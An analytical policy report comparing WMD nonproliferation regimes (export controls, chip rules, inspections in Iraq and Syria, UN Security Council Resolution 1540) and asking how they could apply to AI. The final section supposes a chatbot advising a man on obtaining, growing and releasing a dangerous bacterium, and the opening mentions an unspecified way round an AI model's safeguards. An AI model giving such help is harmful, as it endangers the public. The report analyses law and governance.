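On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, prompt reports of serious ways round its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. The order served mainly to give the government leverage over a company, rather than to deny goods to a buyer.

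Its legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two novel claims. The first is that a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, is controlled technology. US law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter named no such item. The second is that letting someone use a model remotely counts as an export, although three BIS opinions between 2009 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. An American customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

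The US government was concerned about computer attacks, so the case is not a precedent for controlling AI that helps make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But the case does show how differently one government can act from a supplier group. The government chose two models from one company, without publishing a threshold or getting agreement from other countries that have AI developers.

### Why lists fit valves better than files

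An official can measure a valve's bore and lining, which are directly connected to the danger. The amount of computing used to train a model is a much weaker indicator of danger. It does not show whether the model can help someone grow a pathogen, and better training methods can produce the same ability in a model trained with less computing than the threshold. Officials could test each model instead, but they would have to repeat the tests whenever a developer changed the model or its safeguards.

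Export licensing also assumes a transaction. The British manufacturer ships 200 valves once to a named buyer, and officials have weeks to look into the order. A company that offers a model online answers requests from huge numbers of people, and the weights never leave its computers. Controlling access means deciding who may have an account and what the model will do for them, which depends on identity checks, filters and monitoring. If a thief copies the weights, no cargo passes through a port, and customs officers cannot inspect encrypted traffic. The Initiative can ask an owner to turn a ship round, but there is no equivalent once the copy has arrived.

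Export control law can cover some intangible items. The Australia Group already lists software and technology, and a licensing office can forbid a company to email the plans of a chemical reactor. This works reasonably well when the sender and the file are known, but badly for a public service or a published model, where the supplier does not deal with each recipient individually.

The best counter-argument is that governments can control the hardware. Advanced AI chips are physical, few companies can make them, and their performance can be measured. The American rule of November 2026 takes this approach by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule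 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to several countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with exceptions for some American-owned firms.

The new rule is meant to close a gap in the earlier lists. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A data centre that starts serving such customers above the threshold now needs permission even for chips it installed earlier. Exporters are expected to keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A list can control remote access in this way because the building and its machines stay in one place.

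The rule's legal authority is again uncertain. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and had supported a bill to give it more power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also depends on American dominance in chips. A multilateral version would fit best in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, but that group also works by consensus, and Russia is a member.

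Chip controls are probably well suited to slowing a rival state's AI programme, since training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for months. They do much less to stop a small group that wants help with a weapon, because the group can use an ordinary account or run a downloaded model on far too few chips for a data centre operator to notice.

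## Inspection across weapon types in Iraq and Syria

Export licences and interdiction are meant to stop dangerous goods on their way to a buyer, while inspectors look for what a government already has. The IAEA and the OPCW each routinely inspect for one kind of weapon, and the 1540 Committee has no inspectors. But in Iraq, from 1991, UN teams searched for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles at the same time. In Syria, from 2013, the UN investigated chemical attacks, at first through a procedure that also covers biological attacks.

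### Two inspectorates for one country

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition had driven its army out by the end of February 1991. On 3 April the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq had to let international supervisors destroy or remove its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. It also had to hand over any nuclear material usable in a weapon. Iraq accepted these terms on 6 April.

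The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the biological, chemical and missile work. No existing agency could have done it, because the CWC was still under negotiation, the BWC had no inspectors and no treaty covered missiles. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA, which already inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites under the NPT. Under paragraph 13, the IAEA was to inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others that UNSCOM designated.

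The timetable was very optimistic. Iraq had 15 days to declare its weapons, the Secretary-General had 45 days to produce a plan, and inspectors were to finish within 45 days of the Council's approval. The inspections stopped after more than seven years with the work unfinished.

The embargo on Iraq's exports, including oil, would lapse only when the Council agreed that Iraq had met all its weapons obligations. That gave Iraq a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors. The inspectors' authority also had no end date, so a permanent member that wanted to end inspections would have needed a new resolution, which any other permanent member could veto.

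### Shared aircraft and divided loyalties

UNSCOM had a small office in New York under a Swedish diplomat, Rolf Ekéus. It borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, armed forces and laboratories, usually for a few weeks or months. The United States lent it a U-2 reconnaissance plane and Germany lent helicopters. Governments also gave it intelligence about suspect sites. The IAEA set up an Action Team for the nuclear work, and the team relied on UNSCOM for flights, logistics and much of its information.

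The arrangement worked well in the first months. According to the United Nations chronology, a joint team tried to stop a convoy of Iraqi trucks in late June 1991. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the cargo of uranium enrichment equipment. In September another joint team found papers on nuclear weapon design in a Baghdad office, and Iraqi guards held the team in a car park for four days. The teams used UNSCOM's intelligence to decide where to look and relied on IAEA specialists to understand what they found.

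UNSCOM and the IAEA also irritated each other. Some UNSCOM and American officials thought the IAEA too trusting, since it had missed a large secret programme before the war. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, found some UNSCOM methods needlessly confrontational and objected that papers from the car park had reached Washington before Vienna.

UNSCOM and the IAEA each drew up a plan for long-term monitoring, and the Council approved both in October 1991. Iraq called the plans unlawful and accepted them only two years later. In 1996 the Council added a system for tracking Iraq's trade in dual-use goods, which the two bodies ran through a joint unit.

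By 1998 the IAEA and UNSCOM had reached different conclusions. The IAEA reported that it had a coherent picture of the nuclear programme and saw no sign that Iraq could still make a bomb, while UNSCOM still had many unanswered questions. Russia wanted the Council to recognise the nuclear progress separately, and the United States resisted. A single inspectorate would probably have given one cautious verdict on all the weapons programmes, which would have hidden how much further the nuclear inspections had got.

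### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, denied any biological weapons programme. That August, Iraq told the first biological inspection team that it had done some defensive research. When inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, Iraqi officials told them it made animal feed. The claim was hard to disprove because fermenters for feed and for anthrax look much alike.

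UNSCOM made progress by asking foreign suppliers for their sales records. It found that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and Iraq had no credible explanation for about 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological programme, but denied having filled any weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to the commission's investigations and "irrefutable evidence".

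Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then conceded that it had put anthrax and botulinum toxin into bombs and missile warheads, and led inspectors to a chicken farm where crates held more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq had admitted its biological weapons programme before Kamel left, although people often credit him with the whole discovery. Without him, UNSCOM might have waited much longer to learn about the weapons.

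UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996. It recorded that in September 1997 an international panel unanimously found Iraq's fifth supposedly complete biological declaration "incomplete, inadequate and technically flawed". Inspectors had needed four years to get Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme, even with wider access than any treaty gives and an embargo on the country. Inspectors under the BWC would have far less access and leverage.

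### How UNSCOM lost its access

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent, despite repeated obstruction. On 12 June 1996 the Council demanded immediate access to every site UNSCOM designated, and Iraq turned away another team the next day. During a later dispute, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, wrote that the Council had met such challenges "with diminishing vigor".

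France, Russia and China increasingly wanted to ease the sanctions. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had weakened Iraq's incentive to cooperate by suggesting that sanctions might stay even if it met its weapons obligations. In November Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff to leave, and UNSCOM's new head, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, temporarily pulled out most of the others. In January 1998 Iraq complained again that too many inspectors were American or British, and it closed its presidential sites to inspection. Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a compromise under which diplomats accompanied the inspectors, who had visited all eight sites by early April.

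In August 1998 Iraq suspended most of its cooperation, and in October it stopped the rest. Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, reported in December that Iraq was not cooperating fully. UNSCOM and IAEA inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and UNSCOM never returned.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications for its own purposes. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports suggested that it was partly right. UNSCOM needed intelligence from other states because a government that hides its weapons can seldom be caught without it, but those states had other uses for what they learned. The Washington Institute notes that UNSCOM had its own finances and could carry out the Security Council's broad guidelines as it saw fit.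 UNSCOM was much less independent of the governments that lent it people and equipment.

### UNMOVIC and the unanswered questions

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The IAEA kept the nuclear work. Blix, who had left the IAEA, headed UNMOVIC and hired inspectors as UN employees so that they would not answer to their home governments. He accepted intelligence from states but did not give them information in return.

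Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until the United States threatened war. Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 and lasted less than four months. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads. It also found that the Al Samoud 2 missile flew beyond the permitted 150 kilometres, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no active programme to make them.

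Blix would not certify that Iraq was free of banned weapons, because Iraq still could not account for much of its old stock. It had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present or adequate records. Mohamed ElBaradei, who now headed the IAEA, was firmer, telling the Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began two days later.

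After the war the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no weapons stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had probably destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in the same year. The UN inspectors had been much closer to the truth than the governments that overruled them. But they could not have proved that nothing remained, and American and British leaders were unwilling to wait for more inspections.

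The Council ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq team on 29 June 2007. Russia abstained because it thought inspectors should first have formally confirmed that Iraq had been disarmed.

### A UN investigation without a Council vote

The Secretary-General has a separate power to investigate, which was created in response to the chemical attacks of the Iran–Iraq war. The General Assembly asked for it in Resolution 42/37 C of 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 620 the following year. According to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, any UN member can report an alleged attack, and the Secretary-General can then send a team to establish the facts and report to all member states. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF 2026) stresses that the decision is his alone and does not depend on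 the Security Council.

The Mechanism has no permanent inspectors. Governments nominate people and laboratories for a roster. In July 2026 the roster included 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). Voluntary contributions pay for much of the training. In July 2026, 16 experts attended a basic course in Johannesburg, the seventh since 2022. If the earlier courses were of similar size, only about 110 of the 649 qualified experts have taken the course. UNODA planned a pilot simulation exercise for the end of 2026.

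The OPCW now investigates alleged use of chemical weapons in countries that belong to the CWC, and the Mechanism covers other countries. The Mechanism is also the only international way to investigate alleged use of biological weapons, but it has not yet been used for that. Its missions, to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and to Syria in 2013, all concerned chemical weapons.

Syria had not joined the CWC when its government asked the UN to investigate an attack at Khan al-Asal on 19 March 2013, which it blamed on rebels. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up a mission two days later. Within days France and Britain had asked him to investigate other attacks, but Syria did not want the inquiry widened. An advance team waited in Cyprus for five weeks and went home, according to the mission's final report in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General*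 (2013). Syria did not agree to terms for the mission until mid-August.

The Swedish scientist Åke Sellström led the 19-person mission, which included 13 people in the OPCW's component and five in the WHO's. They had been in Damascus for three days when rockets carrying sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta on 21 August. During five-hour ceasefires on each of four days, they interviewed survivors and took samples. They sealed each sample, recorded every transfer and sent portions to OPCW-designated laboratories in five European countries. In September they concluded that attackers had used chemical weapons on a relatively large scale, including against children. By December they had also concluded that there had been four smaller attacks.

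The mission refused to rely on evidence whose handling it could not check. Russia supplied a report of sarin at Khan al-Asal, and France supplied one for the town of Saraqeb, but the mission could not verify the chain of custody for either. The mission also lost evidence because of the delay. After an attack on soldiers at Ashrafiah Sahnaya on 25 August, blood that the Syrian government said it had taken that day tested positive for signs of sarin. Blood that the mission took five days later tested negative, and DNA showed that both sets came from the same people.

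Ban Ki-moon had asked the mission only whether chemical weapons had been used, so it did not name the attackers. After the Ghouta attack, under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stockpile.

### The inquiry into blame, and its end

Attacks continued, many of them with chlorine, and from 2014 an OPCW Fact-Finding Mission investigated them. It could not assign blame either. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)*, adopted that August with Russian support, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the UN to identify those responsible. The resolution reminded Syria of its duty to give "full access to all locations, individuals, and materials" that the investigators had reasonable grounds to see. It also gave the mechanism a one-year mandate, which the Council could extend.

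In 2016 the investigators blamed the Syrian armed forces for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one mustard agent attack. Their seventh report, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 2017 from the Secretary-General* (2017), covered two more cases. At Umm Hawsh, experts determined that the mortar shells had a range of one to two kilometres and had come from the east or south-east, where Islamic State fighters were positioned. In the town of Khan Shaykhun, sarin killed nearly 100 people on 4 April 2017. Human Rights Watch (2017) quotes the investigators as "confident that the Syrian Arab Republic is responsible" for that attack.

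The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. They judged the trip too dangerous for what it might add, since an armed group on the UN's terrorism list held the town and somebody had filled the crater with concrete. Instead, they used satellite images, witnesses, and forensic checks on more than 250 photographs and videos from both places. They also compared the sarin's impurities with chemicals from the stockpile Syria had surrendered to the OPCW, and found a match. They could not compel anyone to hand over documents.

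Russia called the findings unsound and vetoed three attempts to extend the body's mandate. It cast the first veto on 24 October, two days before the report appeared, arguing that the Council should read the report before deciding. On 16 November an American draft won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it. A rival Russian draft, which asked for visits to the scene and criticised the handling of evidence, won four votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*.

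Other countries shared Russia's doubts about method. China and Egypt wanted the investigators to visit the scenes, and Ethiopia, which voted for the American draft, had reservations about the report. On 17 November Japan proposed a 30-day extension, during which the Secretary-General would suggest changes to the body's structure and methods. Twelve Council members voted in favour, Russia and Bolivia voted against, and China abstained. A government mainly worried about method had good reason to accept Japan's proposal, so Russia's refusal suggests that it cared more about protecting its ally.

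The Joint Mechanism lapsed that night. Russia had been able to end it by blocking a renewal. UNSCOM's mandate, by contrast, continued until the Council changed it, which is partly why UNSCOM lasted for years despite Russian and French impatience.

The OPCW, where no state has a veto, then took over the work of assigning blame. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2020 a new OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. Only chemical weapons had an agency that could take over in this way.

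### Inspecting AI developers

Iraq admitted inspectors because it had lost a war and could not sell its oil freely until the inspectors were satisfied. No one has comparable leverage over the United States or China, where most of the leading AI developers are based. Both can also veto any resolution that would send inspectors into their companies. The Council could in principle order inspections in a weaker country, but few frontier developers are based in such countries. National law is a more plausible way to compel inspections. A government could require companies on its territory to admit inspectors, and perhaps let foreign inspectors take part.

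UNSCOM's accounting for growth medium is probably the most useful technique to copy. Inspectors could compare the advanced chips a company has bought, and the electricity its data centres use, with the training it has declared. A large unexplained surplus would justify questions, but it would be weaker evidence than 17 tonnes of growth medium, because the same chips can serve millions of ordinary customers and a company can rent out what it does not need.

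Verifying that an AI model had been destroyed would be much harder than verifying the destruction of Iraq's weapons. UNSCOM could watch a missile being crushed and count the wreckage. Where Iraq had destroyed weapons on its own, inspectors were still trying to confirm it twelve years later, even though those weapons were bulky. A deleted model leaves no debris, and a copy of its weights could be kept on a few disks.

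If somebody released a pathogen that a model had helped to design, the Secretary-General could already send a team. The team might identify the organism, but a blood sample would rarely show whether the attacker had used AI. The team would need records of the attacker's conversations with the model, which might belong to a company in a third country. Unlike traces of sarin in blood, these records last as long as somebody keeps them, but the Mechanism cannot demand them.

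Borrowed inspectors would also have a conflict of interest. Many of the people best able to examine frontier models work for the companies that build them, so an inspector on loan could take a competitor's secrets back to their employer. Putting inspectors on the UN payroll, as Blix did, would reduce the problem if the UN could match the companies' pay. Just as sealed portions of one sample were sent to several laboratories, independent teams could run the same tests on the same model. They would have to use the developer's own computers, or the developer would have to send out copies that someone might steal.

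The General Assembly could also ask the Secretary-General to investigate serious AI incidents at a member's request, as it did in 1987 for chemical and biological attacks. No state can veto an Assembly resolution. The investigators would still need the host government's permission to enter, and in 2013 Syria took almost five months to agree on terms for an investigation it had requested.

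## How the shared instruments and the treaty bodies divided the work

Keeping a dangerous material out of weapons requires defining the hazard, listing the goods that need watching, obliging governments to act, checking that they have acted, helping those that cannot, investigating suspicions and responding to proven breaches. No single body does all of this for all three kinds of weapon. In the table, references to the treaties include their agencies.

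| Job | Weapons treaties | Resolution 1540 | Global Partnership | Supplier groups | PSI | UN inspectors in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the hazard | each covers its own weapon | adds non-State actors | shared political aims | goods with a weapons use | suspect shipments | Resolution 687 |
| Listing items | chemicals and nuclear material, no pathogens | borrows lists, urges national ones | none | detailed common lists | none | dual-use imports |
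| Binding states | members only | all UN members | no | no | no | Iraq |
| Verifying | IAEA and OPCW, nobody for biology | Committee reads laws | donors visit their projects | none | none | inspections on site |
| Assisting | training and advice | matches requests with donors | pays for projects | little | joint exercises | none |
| Investigating | IAEA and OPCW, Security Council for biology | none | none | members share refusals | members share intelligence | yes |
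| Enforcing | agencies report breaches | national law only | donors can stop paying | each state refuses licences | each state stops cargoes | embargo and threat of force |

The Secretary-General's Mechanism has only one of these jobs, investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks.

### Uranium, a pesticide ingredient and an anthrax culture

The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is the isotope uranium-235. If a research reactor in a country without nuclear weapons runs on such fuel, IAEA inspectors check the fuel against the country's records. But as Hiroshima for Peace notes, Article III of the NPT limits these safeguards to verifying that the state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors' job does not include checking whether the fuel is protected from theft.

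The duty to protect nuclear material comes from a separate treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. In October 2025 it had 165 parties, and 138 of them had accepted an amendment that extends the duty from international transport to material stored and used at home (IAEA, 2025). Resolution 1540 puts a similar duty on UN members that have not joined the convention. IAEA advisers review a site's protection only if the government invites them.

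If fuel goes missing, the national police look for it and the government can report the loss to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, in which 145 countries take part. The database received reports of 4,390 incidents from 1993 to 2024. The IAEA counts about 350 of them (8 per cent) as confirmed trafficking or malicious use, and these include ordinary radioactive sources as well as bomb material. If the government itself diverted the fuel, the IAEA's board could report the country to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. But much of the world's highly enriched uranium is in the military stocks of nuclear-armed states, which IAEA inspectors do not visit. Resolution 1540 requires those states to account for and guard that uranium too, but no outside body checks whether they do.

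The nerve-agent precursor in this example is phosphorus trichloride, which pesticide makers buy in bulk. The CWC puts it on Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that UNIDIR (2023) describes as having significant legitimate uses and large commercial production. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must declare its output, and the OPCW may inspect sites that make more than 200 tonnes. The OPCW also monitors trade in listed chemicals. The Australia Group's members require an export licence for phosphorus trichloride.

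If a group wanted only a few drums of a chemical, the quantity would fall far below the CWC's thresholds. Only national law could stop the group, which is why paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 and Article VII of the CWC matter here. National police would also respond first. VERTIC (2025), a London treaty-verification organisation, reported that Spanish police had made arrests over alleged illegal transfers of dual-use chemicals. After an attack, the OPCW could investigate. According to the OPCW's *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), its inspectors train for cases in which the suspects are non-State actors.

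The BWC forbids holding the anthrax culture for hostile purposes but does not list the bacterium. The Australia Group lists it, so its members require licenses to export it. Inside a country, the culture is subject to whatever rules the government has written under paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540, and any official who inspects it will be a national one. The police respond if it is stolen. If somebody uses it as a weapon, health authorities would probably notice first, with help from the World Health Organization, and the Secretary-General could send a team to investigate.

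### How well the pattern holds

The comparison suggests that the shared instruments left definitions and verification to the treaty bodies and added funding, coordination and duties concerning non-State actors. This is largely true of Resolution 1540, which does not define nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 5, which protects the treaties, was written with that division in mind.

Resolution 1540 added more to the rules on some weapons than on others. It added a good deal to the NPT, which has no rule on private actors. It added less to the CWC, whose members already had to pass criminal laws, though the resolution also binds the few states outside the convention, such as Egypt and North Korea. The shared instruments were never the only channel for funding. With support from 17 donors, the IAEA's training centre for nuclear security taught more than a thousand people from 114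 countries in its first two years.

The shared instruments deferred to a treaty body where a capable one existed and took on some of its jobs where none did. In Iraq, UNSCOM did most of the verifying itself, since there was no OPCW in 1991. The supplier groups write their own lists, and because there is still no treaty agency for missiles, an informal supplier group decides which ones to control.

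### Biology without an agency

No single body took over the work that a treaty body would have done in biology. The Australia Group supplied the control list, Resolution 1540 created the duty to keep inventories, and the Global Partnership provided some of the money. The Secretary-General's Mechanism would investigate an attack, but no body carries out routine inspections. The 1540 Committee's experts have found far fewer laws for securing biological materials than for nuclear ones.

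*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements for lessons about AI and concluded that the lack of verification had undermined the BWC. Its main evidence, which is strong, is that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme as a member until defectors exposed it. However, UNSCOM's four years of work in Iraq suggest that inspectors might not have found the Soviet programme quickly.

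A dispute in 2022 tested the procedures for handling an accusation under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Russia alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. Russia called a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the BWC, which ended without an agreed finding because the members decide by consensus. It then made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. Most governments seem to have found the allegation unconvincing, but they had no report from neutral inspectors to cite. The Secretary-General's Mechanism did not apply, because it covers the use of weapons and Russia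 alleged their development.

Resolution 1540 may also have made it easier for governments to do without an inspection agency for the BWC. The United States had rejected the draft BWC protocol in 2001, partly, as Wasil and colleagues note, out of concern for companies' proprietary information. That November President Bush proposed alternatives, including national criminal laws and national oversight of dangerous pathogens. Resolution 1540 made versions of both compulsory less than three years later. The protocol had already failed by then, so this does not prove that the resolution kept the BWC from getting inspectors. But governments that disliked inspection could now point to a binding instrument that did not require it.

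Some BWC members still want an organisation, and VERTIC has published a comparison of their proposals. Of the three cases, the biological one is the closest precedent for AI, because no international agency inspects AI developers either, so a new resolution could not leave the checking to one.

### Who coordinates whom

The 1540 Committee and the treaty bodies coordinate mostly by attending each other's meetings. Feakes (2022), head of the Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), reported in *Open Consultations on the Comprehensive Review of Resolution 1540 (2004)* that since 2016 the Unit had taken part in 17 activities related to the resolution, and the Committee's experts had attended 10 BWC meetings and events. Since 2021 the Committee had also passed on three requests for help, from Botswana, Colombia and Sierra Leone, and the Unit had answered them all.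 These are small numbers for six years, though the Unit has a very small staff.

The overlap with the OPCW is more practical. In March 2026 the two sides worked together on a course in Uganda about illicit chemical transfers, where a UNODA official explained that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons and provides for verification, while the resolution requires national controls. The OPCW lists several of its 2025 courses, including one for Caribbean customs trainers, as contributing to Resolution 1540. Teaching both sets of rules together is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the training the OPCW would have offered without the resolution.

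On the nuclear side, two bodies each claim a central role. In October 2025 the 1540 Committee's chair told an open briefing that the Committee had a "central and coordinating role" in carrying out the resolution (1540 Committee, 2025). At the same event the IAEA cited its own members' resolution on its central role in nuclear security, which includes coordinating international activities "while avoiding duplication and overlap". The claims cover different subjects on paper, but guarding a research reactor's fuel comes under both. There is no sign of an open quarrel, and one of the Committee's experts briefed an IAEA information exchange meeting in 2022 (1540 Committee, 2022).

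Other UN offices work in the same area. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT) said in its *Open briefing for Member States and international, regional and subregional organizations* (2025) that the General Assembly had mandated it to help states keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has a mandate to promote nineteen legal instruments against terrorism (UNODC, 2025).

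Some of the work is duplicated. The Committee keeps a list of states and organisations that offer help, the BWC's support unit keeps its own assistance database, and the Global Partnership runs a separate matchmaking process. A health ministry that needs a pathogen inventory could use either of the first two, while a research institute might be proposing the same project to the third.

Meetings are also frequent. Between 3 February and 26 March 2026, UNODA or its officials took part in at least five seminars and courses on trade controls. Two were in Manila, less than two weeks apart, and the others were in Japan, India and Uganda. The same UNODA official gave an overview of Resolution 1540 at three of them. But the audiences differed, as one Manila meeting was about prosecuting smugglers across borders and the other was for companies as well as officials.

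A shortage of money seems to be forcing closer planning. On 3 March, UNODA met other UN bodies to discuss sharing costs, and participants named incompatible financial rules as an obstacle. On 21 May, UNODA held the first joint meeting of Resolution 1540's regional coordinators, 22 years after the Council adopted the resolution.

Overlap between the instruments mainly burdens small administrations. According to the Stimson Center, states with little capacity struggle to decide what to do first because treaties, UN resolutions and export control arrangements all place demands on them. The Committee's experts could help, but they have no mandate to tell a state which duties matter most. In practice, a state's priorities depend on its existing concerns and on where help is easiest to get. A 2020 survey about the work of national contact points reached 105 of the 123 states that then had one,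 and 34 replied. Many of the respondents found reporting difficult and were unclear about their role.

### Backup or escape route

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term to describe the rules on who owns the genes of crops, where agreements on farming, trade and the environment overlap. Raustiala and Victor define a regime complex as "a collective of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical regimes", where a regime is a set of international rules on one subject. They expect a regime complex to contain many legal inconsistencies, because negotiators in one forum seldom coordinate closely with those in another. Negotiators often avoid open conflict by choosing broad wording that each side can interpret in its own way.

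The WMD instruments fit the definition, except that the Security Council ranks above the rest in law. In paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540, the Council gave up that priority over the weapons treaties, which prevented the worst inconsistencies. The word "appropriate" is a good example of the broad wording that Raustiala and Victor describe.

The case for overlap is that one body can step in when another fails, as the OPCW did over Syria after Russia ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism. Overlap also lets bodies reach separate judgements, as the IAEA and UNSCOM did in Iraq.

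The objection to dividing the work is that governments can choose the forum with the weakest requirements. A state can send the 1540 Committee a report, which nobody will verify on site, and present it as proof of good conduct while resisting a stronger BWC. In 2018 Russia argued that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could assign blame for chemical attacks. Russia failed because the OPCW's members could decide the matter by a two-thirds majority.

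The two arguments seem to differ mostly because they describe different weapons. Overlapping institutions provided real backup for chemical weapons because a second body had trained inspectors, its own budget and a voting rule that kept any one country from blocking a decision. Biological weapons are covered by about as many forums, but in any of them one well-placed government can block an inspection.

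## Whether Resolution 1540 already covers AI that helps make weapons

Much of the worry about AI and weapons of mass destruction concerns biological weapons. No agency inspects for these, and much depends on what Resolution 1540 requires governments to do at home. The resolution, adopted in 2004, does not mention AI or software. This omission matters much more for the supplier of an AI model than for a person who uses it to build a weapon, because the resolution bans the weapon whatever tools the builder uses.

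### A person who plans an attack with a chatbot

Suppose a man with some laboratory training asks a chatbot where to get a dangerous bacterium, how to grow it and how to release it in a crowded building. If he then grows the bacterium for that purpose, he is making a biological weapon. Paragraph 2 requires every state to have a law against that, whether he learned the method from a model, a textbook or a colleague.

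His legal position is less clear before he has obtained anything. Paragraph 2 covers attempts but does not mention planning or preparation, and in many legal systems an attempt begins only when someone goes beyond preparing. Asking questions would rarely count as an attempt, though a court might stretch the word "develop" to cover early work. Resolution 1373 goes further, because it requires states to bring to justice anyone who takes part in the "planning, preparation or perpetration of terrorist acts". That would cover the man if he were a terrorist, but it might not if he were an extortionist or had a private grudge.

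Resolution 1540 also does not require anyone to look for a man at home who asks an AI about weapons. Paragraph 3(c) requires law enforcement that can "detect, deter, prevent and combat" illicit trafficking and brokering, and he is doing neither. A government that wants AI companies to report such conversations to the police has to create that duty itself.

### A company that helps without knowing

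A private AI developer can be a non-State actor under the resolution, because being registered in a state does not mean it acts under that state's authority. Paragraph 2 requires states to forbid such actors to "assist" in making the weapons, and does not specify whether the helper must know what the help is for. Read strictly, it would make offenders of a company whose chatbot unknowingly helped someone make a weapon and of the shop that sold that person a microscope. Governments are very unlikely to read it that way, since criminal law normally punishes an accomplice only for knowing or intended help, and the paragraph leaves states to legislate under their own procedures. The American statute on biological weapons, for instance, uses the words "knowingly assists". A company therefore probably commits no offence if it is unaware that its chatbot is being used to make a weapon.

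That changes if the company's filters flag the account, an employee reads the conversation and nobody closes the account. A prosecutor could then argue that the company knew. This gives companies an awkward incentive to monitor users less, because close monitoring makes them more likely to acquire guilty knowledge.

Paragraph 3 is about prevention and does not depend on anyone's intentions, which might make it a better fit for the company, but it applies mainly to "related materials". A model counts as related material only if it "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use the weapons and is also covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or included on a national control list. A capable general-purpose model might meet the first condition, but it would currently fail the second almost everywhere.

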